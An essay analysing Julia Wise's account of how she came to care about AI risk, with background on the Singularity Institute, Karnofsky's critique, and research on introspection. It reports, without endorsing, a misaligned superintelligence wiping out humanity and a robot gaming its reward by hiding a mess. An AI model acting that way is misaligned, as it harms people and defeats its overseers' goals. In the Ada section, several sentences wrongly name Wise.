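# Julia Wise's account of how she came to care about AI safety

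## Julia Wise, effective altruism and AI risk from 2011 to 2022

Julia Wise works at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the effective altruism (EA) movement, and has written publicly about giving since 2011. The movement uses evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Many in the movement knew Wise for her donations to global health charities. On 5 May 2022 she published *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization*, a short essay on how she came to worry about AI risk. AI risk is the danger that AI more capable than humans causes a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Work meant to reduce that danger, whether technical research or policy, is called AI safety.

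Cause prioritization, the term in the essay's title, means deciding which problems, such as malaria or AI risk, deserve money and work first. It is usually harder than choosing a charity within a cause. A donor who has chosen malaria can compare charities by what they spend on each bed net and how many deaths the nets prevent. There is no similar measure for comparing a child saved this year with a slightly lower chance of a disaster decades away, so donors have to rely on judgement, which their personal history can influence.

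### Wise's work and writing

Wise studied sociology at Bryn Mawr College and was a mental health social worker before she joined CEA in 2015. In June 2017 she became president of Giving What We Can, a society founded in 2009 whose members pledge to donate part of their income, normally at least a tenth. CEA began in 2012 as an umbrella body for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on their careers. In the post introducing her as president, Wise wrote that she and her husband, the programmer Jeff Kaufman, had taken the pledge together five years earlier (Giving What We Can, 2017). In *Still donating half* (2024), she recalled that they had pledged 30% of their income and aimed to give half.

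Wise led Giving What We Can until 2020. In 2017 she was also Community Liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism, where members of the movement could approach her about problems within it. The Centre still used that title for her on a staff page from after 2020 and in January 2025, so it was almost certainly her title when the essay appeared. She now leads the Centre's Community Health team. She also sat on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell for some years.

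Her early blog was *Giving Gladly*, and 80,000 Hours published three of her posts in 2011 and 2012. She now writes about effective altruism, parenting and other subjects at *Otherwise*, where the 2022 essay also appeared.

Wise first encountered the idea of AI risk on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew up around a long series of essays on reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He worked at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Effective altruism (EA) did not yet have a name, and Wise wrote in *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality* (2025) that LessWrong was one of the best places to discuss the ideas now associated with it. Her first post, in 2011, was about taking a well-paid job in order to donate more, which people later called earning to give. She read much of the site that summer and found its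 intensity both off-putting and fascinating. Her training had accustomed her to thinking about ethics and emotions, and much less about statistics or economics. In Boston she went to LessWrong meetups because she enjoyed them, but the meetups she hosted were for EA, which she believed was saving lives. She put AI risk aside and did not explain her reasons until 2022.

### The argument for AI risk

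In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky summarized the argument the Singularity Institute was making in those years. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every way that matters. Such a machine would probably have a goal and choose whatever actions best served it. Because it would outthink people, it could reshape the world to suit that goal, and nobody could stop it. The things humans value are a tiny part of all the things a machine could aim at, so unless its builders chose its goal with great care, the goal would almost certainly leave most of them out. The machine would then wipe out humanity, or do worse, while pursuing something else. So somebody should work out in advance how to give a machine a goal that fits what humans want. The institute called this "Friendliness theory".

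### What a donor could pay for in 2011

Donors who wanted measured results could turn to GiveWell. Its November list, *Top Charities* (2011), ranked the Against Malaria Foundation first. The foundation supplies insecticide-treated bed nets in sub-Saharan Africa at about $5 a net. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats children for parasitic worms, ranked second. GiveWell estimated that about $5 would protect a child for ten years. To choose these charities, its staff considered hundreds of organisations, read the independent research on their programmes, and made field visits to the strongest candidates.

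GiveWell also asked whether a charity could use more money. It had stopped recommending VillageReach, an earlier favourite that ran health logistics in Africa. Kaufman explained in *New GiveWell Top Charities* (2011) that VillageReach still looked effective but had all the money it needed for the time being.

The Singularity Institute would have struggled with that test. Karnofsky (2011) interviewed its staff early in the year and published his notes, which describe theoretical work on questions such as how to build a program that keeps the same overall goal as it repeatedly rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky was turning his essays into two books on rationality. Other staff were trying to publish papers in academic venues, and a fellowship programme brought in visitors for a few months at a time. The institute spent about $500,000 a year, and its highest salary, Yudkowsky's, was around $80,000.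 It had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel.

Karnofsky then asked whether much more money would lead to much more activity. The staff answered that they had no immediate plans for more funding. They said they were laying groundwork, and that a project to build a safe AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. So even a LessWrong reader who accepted every step of the argument for AI risk could reasonably wonder what another thousand dollars would do at the institute, when the same sum would buy about 200 bed nets.

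### Karnofsky's dispute with the institute

On the GiveWell blog (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors to do good.

In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky told the staff that he accepted many of their most controversial premises but was far from convinced that they had the right team or approach. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents, publications or products that sold. The staff replied that they were pursuing academic publication. They were wary of patents and products because releasing general advances in AI might help others build a dangerous system sooner. Some supporters had told Karnofsky that the stakes made the project worth funding even if its chance of success was infinitesimal. He rejected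 this as a "Pascal's Mugging", an argument in which someone extracts money by promising a vast payoff at a tiny probability. The staff agreed and said they did not rely on that argument.

That May, Karnofsky raised his doubts with one of the institute's donors, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He compared the situation to having a terminal illness and looking for a cure even if the time isn't ideal for research. Karnofsky thought it was more like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted the whole picture. He found the institute's concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that he expected them not to apply to what actually happened.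 Tallinn thought the institute seemed to have enough funding for its work at the time.

Karnofsky set out his full case on LessWrong in May 2012. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that a team which built a supposedly friendly superintelligence and switched it on would cause a catastrophe, however carefully it had checked its theory, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also accused the institute of ignoring the difference between an agent, which acts to bring about a goal, and a tool, which calculates an answer and shows it to a person. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which ranks and displays routes but leaves the decision to the driver. He argued that very capable AI might take this safer form, which would make work on friendly agents irrelevant or even harmful. He also thought the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to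 general AI, and said nobody had publicly argued for such a jump. In his view, more gradual progress would give later researchers better tools and make the early theory obsolete.

Karnofsky was blunter about the organisation itself, which he thought had few impressive endorsements and little output for each member of staff. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He concluded that donors would probably serve the institute's own mission better by withholding money from it. Those who wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction could save through a fund earmarked for that purpose until they found something better to support.

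Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft. He agreed with many of the complaints, especially those about past competence, and said the institute had not answered the others in clear writing. He followed up with *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012). Commenters were divided over it, and one passed on a sceptic's summary, "yes we are bad but we will improve".

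The two sides came closest to locating their disagreement in early 2014, in emails that Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser later made public. Karnofsky had in mind a donor with a few thousand dollars and little time. If a good dentist who knew nothing about Africa wanted to spend a week doing whatever would most benefit Africa, Karnofsky would probably tell him to spend it working as a dentist. Likewise, he thought people who understood malaria but not AI should give to malaria charities until they knew more, however much they cared about future generations. Yudkowsky found this more reasonable than the view he had attributed to Karnofsky, but he still thought that anyone whose aim was the long-run future should keep looking and would not end up choosing to fund bed nets. He asked Karnofsky to separate three claims: that an explosive growth in machine intelligence is coming and could kill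 everyone, that the world is not on course to handle it, and that MIRI can help.

Muehlhauser wrote that people without the time to study the subject would ask whether accomplished academics agreed with MIRI, whether its researchers had normal credentials, and whether it submitted its arguments to peer review. He conceded that the answers were mostly no, so it was sensible for outsiders to stay unconvinced even if MIRI was right.

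Peter Hurford, another member of the movement, also had doubts. He posted three sceptical pieces on LessWrong in July and August 2013 about efforts to reduce extinction risk, according to the *Timeline of effective altruism*. These doubts show that a well-informed donor could take AI risk seriously and still decline to fund the one organisation that the argument seemed to support, though they don't reveal what Wise herself was thinking in 2011.

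### What had changed by 2017 and 2022

In June 2016 Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which described the subject in terms that working AI researchers could use. It discussed faults that a system might show in training or in use. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because its instructions didn't mention vases, or earn its reward by hiding a mess instead of removing it. Researchers can build small versions of such failures, try a remedy and measure whether it works. MIRI's kind of mathematics could not be checked this way, so the work could go on looking successful even if the researchers had misjudged which theorems mattered. Kaufman, who had criticised MIRI on this point in 2015, wrote in *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022) that the paper had an enormous impact on the field.

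By the time Wise took a fresh look at the field, after 2017, it was no longer tied to a single charity. It had also grown to include projects on AI policy, which she found easier to understand than MIRI's work.

Much larger funders appeared. In 2014 Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a foundation that looks for the grants likely to do the most good. By 2023 it had recommended about $2 billion in grants across all its causes, according to the host of a podcast interview with Karnofsky on Podchaser. In the 2014 emails Karnofsky had thought it highly likely that he would end up promoting MIRI "or something at least as weird", and in March 2023 he took leave from the foundation to explore working on AI safety directly.

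With the new money, large funders had already paid for most of the obvious projects by 2022, which left small donors few clear places to give. In May 2022 Wise wrote that not much obvious AI safety work still lacked funding. A month later Kaufman made a broader claim about longtermist projects, meaning those that aim to benefit the distant future. He said the solid ones were short of people and could only grow so fast, but were not short of money. Wise and Kaufman are married and decide together where to give, so these are hardly independent observations, and neither offered figures. Still, a small donor in 2022 was in a similar position to one in 2011, when the institute had no immediate plans for extra money.

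The abundance of funding ended in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the movement lost one of its largest sources of money. Wise later described EA projects cutting their budgets and closing down.

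## What Wise says changed her mind

Wise warns at the start of the essay that how she came to worry about AI was far from an ideal way to make a decision. She lists several influences, some of them unflattering, and does not rank them.

### Thoughts and motives in 2011

In *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization*, Wise separates what she consciously thought in the summer of 2011 from what she now thinks was going on unconsciously. She recalls thinking that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what humans want, might well be the end of everything. She also thought that this might not be so bad, since there was so much suffering in the world, and that she didn't know what anyone was going to do about it anyway.

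Wise accepted that AI could destroy humanity, but she was not convinced that this would be terrible or that anyone could help prevent it, both of which a donor would need to believe.

She did not spell out her deeper motives to herself at the time. Looking back, she thinks she was already so dedicated to global health that she didn't want another cause competing with it. Giving money to MIRI seemed to be the only concrete thing a person could do about AI risk, and she didn't understand what MIRI was doing or how it would help. The people involved also all seemed to be "California tech guys", whose culture she didn't share.

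Wise's confusion about MIRI would have been a respectable reason even if she had stated it openly. It is close to her third conscious thought, and Karnofsky had similar doubts after questioning the institute's staff at length. Her loyalty to global health and her distance from the tech crowd don't match any of her conscious thoughts, and neither has any bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The loyalty did involve a real trade-off, because a dollar for MIRI was a dollar less for bed nets. But that was a reason to compare the two causes carefully, and Wise remembers not wanting them to compete.

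Her picture of the LessWrong crowd was roughly right, judging by the site's own survey. In *2011 Survey Results*, 89% of the 1,090 respondents were men and about a third were computer scientists. Only 63 worked in the social sciences, the field closest to Wise's training. The average age was 27. The results give no figure for California, so she may have based that part of her description more on the best-known members than on the typical reader. Respondents also disagreed about AI. Asked which catastrophe they feared most, 16.5% chose unfriendly AI, slightly fewer than the 17.8% who chose an engineered pandemic.

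### A colleague's alarm in 2017

Wise dates the change to 2017. A friend and colleague who had worked for MIRI in its early days spoke with some old friends and came away especially worried about short AI timelines, which are estimates that very capable AI will arrive soon. Wise saw how concerned her colleague was, and it "clicked".

Wise writes that this colleague got through to her because she felt like "My People". The colleague was a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit, not a California tech guy, and a member of Giving What We Can, the society whose pledge Wise had also taken. Wise then began to take the danger seriously, and to feel viscerally that superhuman AI could be very bad for everything she cared about if it arrived before people were ready.

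Wise doesn't attribute her change of mind to a new technical argument. She doesn't say what the old friends had told her colleague, which dates they had in mind or what evidence they had. Timelines on LessWrong were fairly long when she first read it. The median respondent to the 2011 survey expected the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, in 2080. So a warning that it might come much sooner may have been news to her, but she doesn't say what she had expected.

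A friend's alarm can be good evidence, even for someone who can't follow her reasons. If a friend who is a doctor looks worried about a symptom, it makes sense to get it checked. How much the alarm should count depends on what the friend knows and how easily she worries. Wise says the colleague had worked in the field, which is relevant, but most of the traits she lists concern background and values, and a civil rights lawyer, for example, has no special insight into how fast AI will advance.

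Those traits could still have mattered indirectly. As long as the worried people all seemed to be programmers from one place, Wise could attribute their worry to their culture. That explanation worked less well for a lawyer from Detroit who gave to charity as Wise did. It could still be partly right, since the colleague had worked at MIRI and some of the old friends may have come from there too. If they had, the alarm that Wise took seriously in 2017 came indirectly from the same group that had put her off in 2011.

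By her account, Wise began to worry about AI first, and that led her to look again at what could be done. She then found AI policy projects that made more sense to her than MIRI's work, and these removed one of her old objections.

### Moods and children

Wise also describes two influences that worked more slowly, and she gives no dates for either.

The first concerns net-negative lives, which contain more bad than good for those who live them. Wise worries that some people and animals have such lives. She has noticed that this worry is related to her depression and is a lot stronger when she is doing worse.

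This bears on her second thought from 2011. If most lives are good, extinction is an enormous loss because it prevents all the good lives that would have followed. But someone who believes that a large share of lives are net-negative has to weigh the suffering that would end against the happiness that would be lost, and may be unsure which is greater. Including animals can make extinction seem even less of a loss, because there are so many of them and many live badly. So a person who starts to see the world as more or less bleak can change her mind about how much is at stake, even if her beliefs about AI stay the same.

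In a note she added to the essay after publishing it, Wise says that her sense of the outside world shifts with her internal state, and that she doesn't know whether her impression was more accurate in the low mood or the better one. She also doesn't say how she was feeling in 2011 or 2017, so readers can't use her mood to explain what she thought in either year.

The other influence was having children. Once she had them, she had a gut-level feeling that it was extremely important for them to have long and healthy lives. A person who is undecided about whether the world contains more happiness than suffering can still care about preventing extinction because she is quite certain that she doesn't want particular children to die. Short timelines would strengthen this feeling, because they put the danger within the lifetimes of children who are already alive, though Wise doesn't draw that connection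 herself.

### What each influence could affect

The case for giving to AI safety can be written, very roughly, as a product:

expected benefit = P × H × R

Here P is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if nobody does anything more to prevent it, H is how bad the catastrophe would be, and R is the fraction of the risk that a gift would remove. If any of the three is close to zero, so is the benefit. Wise's conscious position in 2011 was that P might be substantial, but she doubted that H was large and saw no way to raise R above zero. Someone with those views could consistently give everything to malaria charities.

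Attention affects whether someone estimates the three quantities at all, though it is not a factor in the product. Several of the influences Wise names seem to have mainly affected her attention. Her loyalty to global health and her sense that the AI crowd were not her kind of people discouraged her from looking into AI safety, but the colleague's familiar background gave her a reason to do so.

Her moods and her children could change H. Her confusion about MIRI lowered her estimate of R, and the arrival of AI policy work could raise it. The colleague's worry about short timelines is the only influence in the essay that bears on P, and Wise heard it second-hand. She gives no probability for 2011 or 2017, so we can't tell whether her estimate of the danger rose or she began to feel a danger she had already accepted. Her word "viscerally" suggests that at least a large part of the change was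 in how she felt.

Only some of the influences Wise lists are biases. Disliking a group's culture is one, because it is a poor guide to whether the group's members are right. But a parent who comes to value long lives more because they care about their children has made no factual mistake and has not reasoned badly. The moods are harder to classify, because they could affect both her estimate of how much suffering there is in the world, which is partly a question of fact, and her view of how heavily it should count against happiness, which is a value judgment.

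### What she did and did not change

Wise became more willing to donate to AI safety, but so had many other people, and she saw little obvious work that still lacked money. So she kept giving to a mix of global health, which she still valued highly, and community-building (work to enlarge or support the EA movement itself). She also kept her job. It already served the movement as a whole rather than any one cause, and she didn't think she could be more useful working directly on AI safety.

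Wise did start encouraging other people to consider working on global catastrophic risks (dangers that could do severe harm across the whole world), including AI.

This seemingly small result of a large change of belief fits the product above. Wise now took P and H seriously, but R was still low for her own money because other donors had already given. R could be higher for someone else's career, especially if Kaufman was right a month later that the solid projects lacked people rather than money. It therefore made sense for her to act on her new concern by encouraging others. Readers also can't judge how much she changed her mind from her donations alone.

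### How well people know their own reasons

The essay relies entirely on Wise's memory. She wrote it five years after she changed her mind and eleven years after she first encountered the idea. Psychologists disagree about how well people can report the causes of their own choices, even after much less time.

More encouraging evidence comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent, which differed in nine respects, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers inferred from these choices how much weight each person had given to each feature, then compared the results with the weights the person reported. A perfect match would give a correlation of 1. The average was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a version in which people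 chose between films. When the team described the rental task to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted only 0.44 on average. Participants also reported their weights more accurately than outside observers could estimate them, even though the observers saw all the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy. This suggests that participants were probably drawing on some knowledge of their own minds, not just guessing from their behaviour.

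That should make readers slower to dismiss Wise's account, but her task was much harder than that of the participants, who reported on many similar choices they had just made. Morris and colleagues caution that people may be less accurate about social choices, where they may not want to know or admit their own biases. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people's ratings of their own insight did not predict who would do well, so a writer who sounds perceptive about herself may still be wrong.

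*Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* (2021) summarises older, less encouraging work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people often misreport why they did something. Such errors are especially likely when the real influence was subtle or far in the past, and people then explain their behaviour with whatever theory comes to mind. For Wise, that theory could have been tribalism, which is a popular explanation for bad reasoning among the people she was writing for, and someone trained in sociology might think of it sooner than most. It may still be the right explanation. Her admission is unflattering, which counts in her favour, though readers who value honesty about bias may also admire her for making it.

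Nisbett and Wilson thought people know well what they are feeling or attending to at a given moment, and doubted mainly their explanations of it. By that standard, Wise's memory of having been annoyed, or of having thought that extinction might not be so bad, is probably more reliable than her explanation of why she reacted that way, although eleven years could have made either less accurate. She marks the difference herself when she introduces her hidden motives as what she thinks was going on.

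The essay is therefore useful evidence of which influences Wise recognises, but it cannot show how much each one mattered. The method that Morris and colleagues used cannot measure this either, because it needs many similar choices and Wise changed her mind about AI only once. We also cannot know what she would have thought without the colleague in 2017. The growth of AI policy work might have persuaded her a year or two later anyway, or she might have continued to find the subject irritating.

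### Subcultures and annoyance

Wise ends by writing that belonging to a subculture doesn't say much about how right a person is. Subcultures come up with ideas that differ from the mainstream, and some of these are valuable while many are pointless or harmful. Her example is cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. People on LessWrong were very keen on it in 2011, and she thinks it rightly gets much less attention than AI safety.

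The census supports her account of the enthusiasm for cryonics, though few respondents had acted on it. Some 53.5% were considering cryonics and 4.3% had signed up. One commenter on the results found that people with stronger ties to the site were more likely to have signed up or to be considering it, and more likely to name unfriendly AI as the greatest danger. A newcomer who accepted both ideas because clever people on LessWrong believed them would have been making the same mistake as one who rejected both because those people seemed strange.

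Wise thinks homogeneity makes it harder for a group to win over outsiders. Outsiders may lose interest because the members don't share or address their concerns. Or they may never seriously listen because the members put them off in some basic social or demographic way. Both descriptions fit her own experience in 2011.

She also says her annoyance at "AI people" could have alerted her at the time that group identity was driving her thinking more than logic was. This suggestion is practical because a person can notice annoyance as it happens, without any theory about her hidden motives. Annoyance can't settle who is right, since people who are wrong are often annoying too. But Wise already accepted that AI might end everything, and irritation with the people saying so was a strange response to that thought.

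## How readers responded

Wise posted *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization* on her own blog and on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The forum post reached 270 karma, a score based on readers' votes. It drew 14 comments, three of them Wise's own replies, and a critical exchange followed in January 2024. Most commenters thanked her. Aaron Mayer, who said his feelings had been almost identical over the years, liked her openness about depression because many people in the movement are reluctant to mention such things to people they know semi-professionally.

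Three weeks after Wise published the essay, Nash (2022) listed it among seven top links in the newsletter *Monthly Overload of EA*. In *I'm collecting content that showcases epistemic virtues, any suggestions?*, alejoacelas (2022) asked for examples of good habits of thought for a university group, and chose Wise's essay to illustrate honesty about one's motives for a belief.

Readers could admire Wise's candour even if they thought the danger from AI was imaginary, so their praise doesn't show whether they agreed with her. The commenters also chose to reply, so they aren't a random sample of her readers. Anyone who thought the story discreditable may have hesitated to say so to someone who had just described her depression.

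### Accepting the logic and resenting it

In the highest-scoring comment, Erin Braid shared a draft from the previous year about her own change of heart. She had read Yudkowsky's essays around 2012 and quickly agreed that superintelligent machines whose values didn't perfectly match human ones could be a disaster. But she was angry about how prominent AI was in effective altruism. She felt that without it, the movement could have won much wider acceptance and saved more children from malaria. She didn't quite object, because she thought it would be worth allowing some deaths now to stop an AI from killing everyone, but she was upset about the dead children.

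Wise had not wanted another cause to compete with global health for her own donations. Braid was thinking about other people, who might have given to malaria charities if talk of AI hadn't put them off. She later grew more cynical and decided that AI had probably not been their real objection. She also came to feel that people who cared about global health and would never care about AI were doing good work outside the movement anyway.

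Another reason was that AI safety had become more concrete. Braid remembered the early essays as extremely insistent but offering readers little to do. They could move to Berkeley, devote their lives to blogging about ethics or spend $100,000 on cryonics, and these seemed to be the best ways to prove oneself a "True Believer". She was willing to believe the argument but wary of becoming that sort of believer. She thought that when there was no actual work to do, acting like one was the only way to show you had understood.

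Braid's point goes further than Wise's complaint that she couldn't see how MIRI would help. A cause without useful work is a poor place to donate, and on Braid's account it also changes how its supporters behave socially, because they have to show their commitment in some other way. Wise replied that the drive to prove you belong was another of those "under-the-surface things that's surprisingly powerful". In her essay, group identity had mostly kept her away from AI safety. The drive to belong instead pushes people who are already in the group, or hope to join it, toward the cause, and it could have led some LessWrong readers to profess more worry about AI than the arguments had made them feel.

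Braid's draft also listed practice in thinking about longtermism as a cause. She had written that note about a year earlier and could no longer remember exactly what she had meant by it.

### What a low mood does to judgement

Wise's remark that she worries more about net-negative lives when she is depressed started the liveliest discussion. Denise Melchin had noticed the same pattern in herself but drew a different lesson from it. She has to make an effort to remember how badly off many people and animals are, except when she is in a bad mood and sees it intuitively. Her own life is privileged, and she feared that forgetting how others suffer would lead her to prioritize creating happy future people over helping those who are worst off now.

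Wise answered that neither conclusion was clearly right, and that she too worried that being happy made it easy to neglect what life was like for others. But she thought she had been "sloppy" in 2011 to conclude from the amount of suffering in the world that AI ending everything might not be so bad. The world could well get better, she thought, and unaligned AI could make things worse.

Her two corrections are easier to see in symbols. Let W be the value of the future if there is no AI catastrophe, and C the value of whatever follows one. The harm done by the catastrophe is then

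H = W − C

As an example with invented numbers, someone might value the world as it is at −10 and assume it will stay that way. If extinction ends everything, C is 0 and H is −10, so extinction looks like an improvement. If the world instead has an even chance of improving to +50, W becomes 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 50 = 20, and extinction is a serious loss. If the world stays at −10 but the AI creates suffering on a huge scale, so that C is −40, then H is 30 and even a pessimist has reason to prevent the catastrophe.

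A pessimist could reply, correctly, that the world might also get worse without AI. Wise's corrections show that a gloomy view of the present isn't enough to make H negative, though they don't prove that H is positive. They also don't resolve Melchin's concern about how to weigh people who are suffering now against happy people who don't exist yet. Someone can find that hard while being quite sure that extinction would be terrible.

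In a side thread on *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization*, an anonymous reader said it was a very common mistake to extrapolate from the happiness or suffering in one's own life to the average person's. But another reader had first become concerned about net-negative lives during a particularly happy period, and had since seen little connection between the concern and how their own life was going. The feeling did shift somewhat at especially good or bad moments, but the reader found it hard to tell whether that was biased extrapolation or a change in the "empathy gap", the distance between one's own state and the suffering of others.

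If people project their own misery onto everyone else, they should discount what they believe in a low mood, but if misery helps them imagine how other miserable lives feel, they should perhaps discount what they believe when they are cheerful. Concern would rise as mood falls under either explanation, so the pattern Wise and Melchin noticed doesn't show which is right. Better evidence about how people and animals fare would help more than further introspection.

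Four days after the essay appeared, a forum post in favour of having children quoted Wise's remark about her own children as a sign that parenthood connects people to the future. A parent objected in the comments that having a child had made her more open to helping people in the very short term and hadn't made her think further ahead at all. Wise wrote that this didn't surprise her and that she hadn't meant to make a claim about anyone else's experience.

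### The objection of January 2024

Spencer Becker-Kahn read the essay almost two years late and acknowledged doing so at a time of unusual scepticism about the arguments for AI risk. Becker-Kahn took its message to be roughly that the early AI crowd could be irritating and still be right, so people should sometimes listen to messages from outside their own subculture. But Wise herself began to care when someone who "felt like one of your own" was worried and made her feel the danger viscerally.

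Becker-Kahn thought Wise would have done better to work through the arguments and data herself, or to find a set of experts on AI and risk and defer to them. As Becker-Kahn read it, Wise had paid more attention to a friend's emotional appeal than to the arguments available at the time, which sounded like the opposite of the lesson she was drawing.

The objection is strong and can be taken further. The process Wise describes would have worked the same way if the colleague had been mistaken. A trusted friend with the right background who looked frightened could have led her to worry about almost anything. Wise herself concludes that belonging to a subculture is little evidence of whether a person is right, and this must apply to her own people as well as to the Californians.

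Wise replied, "Yep, that's all true." She said that people do decide what to pay attention to, and which arguments to dig into, based on arbitrary factors and tribalism. Ideally, she said, she would have had a less arbitrary way to decide where to focus.

Her reply means the essay describes how attention works, and that description can be accurate even if she behaved badly. The advice can also be sound, just as a driver who nearly crashed while texting is well placed to warn others about phones. If Wise had treated her annoyance in 2011 as a warning sign, she might have looked at AI safety six years earlier, before a friend became alarmed.

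Becker-Kahn's summary is also a little unfair to Wise. She had spent the summer of 2011 reading the arguments and had already accepted that misaligned AI might be the end of everything. She describes seeing how worried her colleague was, not being appealed to.

The defence that a friend's worry only draws attention to a topic works if the person then reads about it and is persuaded by what she reads. It fits Wise's account less well, because she was already worried when she took a fresh look at the field. She mentions looking only for what might be done, not at whether the danger was real. Kaufman, by contrast, made his own inquiry in 2017.

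### Beliefs with arbitrary causes

Philosophers call influences of this sort irrelevant. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as one that has affected someone's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later realized that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. He seemed to believe in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which was no reason to think it sound.

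Irrelevant influences shape nearly everything people believe, so if they always undermined a belief, hardly any belief would be justified. Vavova proposes asking whether the influence makes error probable or merely possible. She imagines an experiment in which people watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then write to say that subliminal cues in the video had primed half of the participants to read the data that way. A participant can't dismiss the letter by reasoning that pet therapy does work, that she believes it does, and that she must therefore have been in the half that wasn't primed. She now knows there is an even chance that the experimenters distorted her judgement.

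Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason can't rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule, which would require people to revise a belief whenever they lacked independent proof of their own reliability, because nobody could provide such proof for all their beliefs at once.

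On Vavova's view, Cohen did have reason to worry if he thought the two universities were equally good. Their students disagreed, so one group was wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was the other group and not his own. He could have worried somewhat less if Harvard's professors had been far more charismatic, because their students would then have been more likely to follow them uncritically.

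If the alarmed friend in 2017 had been a California programmer who knew exactly what Wise's colleague knew, Wise might well have been unmoved, judging by her own account of what got through to her. The evidence would have been the same, so affinity partly explains her response. That gives her a reason to check her belief, but affinity is not evidence that the belief is true or false.

Her earlier indifference does at least as badly on the same test, since it rested partly on annoyance and on loyalty to another cause. If the colleague's familiar background only offset the annoyance, Wise may have ended up closer to the view an unbiased reader of LessWrong would have held all along. It could also have moved her too far the other way, and her essay doesn't show which happened.

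The worry of Wise's colleague, who had worked at MIRI, may have been partly informative. MIRI attracted people who already feared AI, so fear among its former staff is not very surprising. But Wise writes that her colleague "got particularly worried" after talking to her old friends, which suggests that something had changed. A rise in worry is better evidence than a long-held worry, though asking what the friends had said would have been better still.

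Yarandi (2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify abandoning the belief. In Yarandi's example, a historian of medicine, the daughter of a prominent communist, finds documents showing that the Soviets contained an outbreak of plague, and a friend suggests that her upbringing has made her too ready to believe them. The historian could try to find out how far her upbringing affects her judgement, look for more documents, or see whether the evidence persuades someone without her background. Yarandi thinks the historian has good reason to do these things but no duty to. Wise's situation seems to be a gray case, and the natural check would have been to reread the case for AI risk, or go through it with a friend who had no ties to MIRI or effective altruism.

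Eli Lifland attempted something similar two months after Wise's essay, which he said had vaguely inspired him. In *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk*, Lifland (2022) sorted his hesitations into those that should affect his estimate of the danger and those that probably should not. He put disagreement among many intelligent people in the first group, and his enjoyment of being contrarian and his wish for children in the second. He found it hard to accept that AI might be the most likely reason for any children he had to die young. Having children had made Wise care more about the danger, while wanting them made Lifland reluctant to believe in it, so neither reaction is much evidence about AI itself.

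He also noticed that he had a reason to doubt anyone who worried about AI. He found it too convenient that AI experts thought their own field was the most important one, and he thought other people who worried didn't know enough.

### Someone who began with the arguments

Becker-Kahn preferred to study the arguments directly. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* is by a Finnish data scientist who calls herself Ada, who tried that and was still undecided in 2022. She had a degree in machine learning, built AI systems for a living and helped to run effective altruism in Finland.

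For several years Wise avoided the question. She told herself that she didn't know enough, and then that she wasn't talented enough to work on AI risk anyway. She considered other dangers, such as a deadly disease escaping from a laboratory, far more likely, until she noticed that she seemed to find catastrophes likely only in fields she knew nothing about.

In 2021 Wise decided to read until she understood why so many people around her were worried about AI. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made her take the risk less seriously, partly because of a passage about borrowing values from AIs built by aliens in other universes. After reading Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, she believed people could approach the subject sensibly, though it still seemed far from any method she knew. She then took a course on AI safety with people from elsewhere.

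The reading did not free her from social pressure. In discussions she slipped into an "AI safety compatible" persona, using the right jargon and talking about the problem as something "we" should work on. After the course meetings she felt relieved that nobody had noticed anything. She came to think that the persona's opinions were changing while her own were not. She was also afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter, which would have been awkward for someone so involved in the movement.

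Eventually Ada asked the people around her what they had read before they were convinced. The most common answer was that they had always thought the subject important, and had started reading for that reason. If that is typical, Wise was unusual mainly in admitting that conviction came first. But Ada's sample was small, and she found exceptions. Three people on the course who had known machine learning before they came to AI safety all named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence, though the book had put Ada off.

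Ada's account includes almost the reverse of Wise's story. A friend of Ada's reported taking AI risk less seriously because Ada, who knew about AI, didn't seem to think it important. Ada knew her doubts were "hesitant rambling" and not a considered view, but the friend couldn't easily tell. Wise could likewise have mistaken her colleague's alarm for a considered view.

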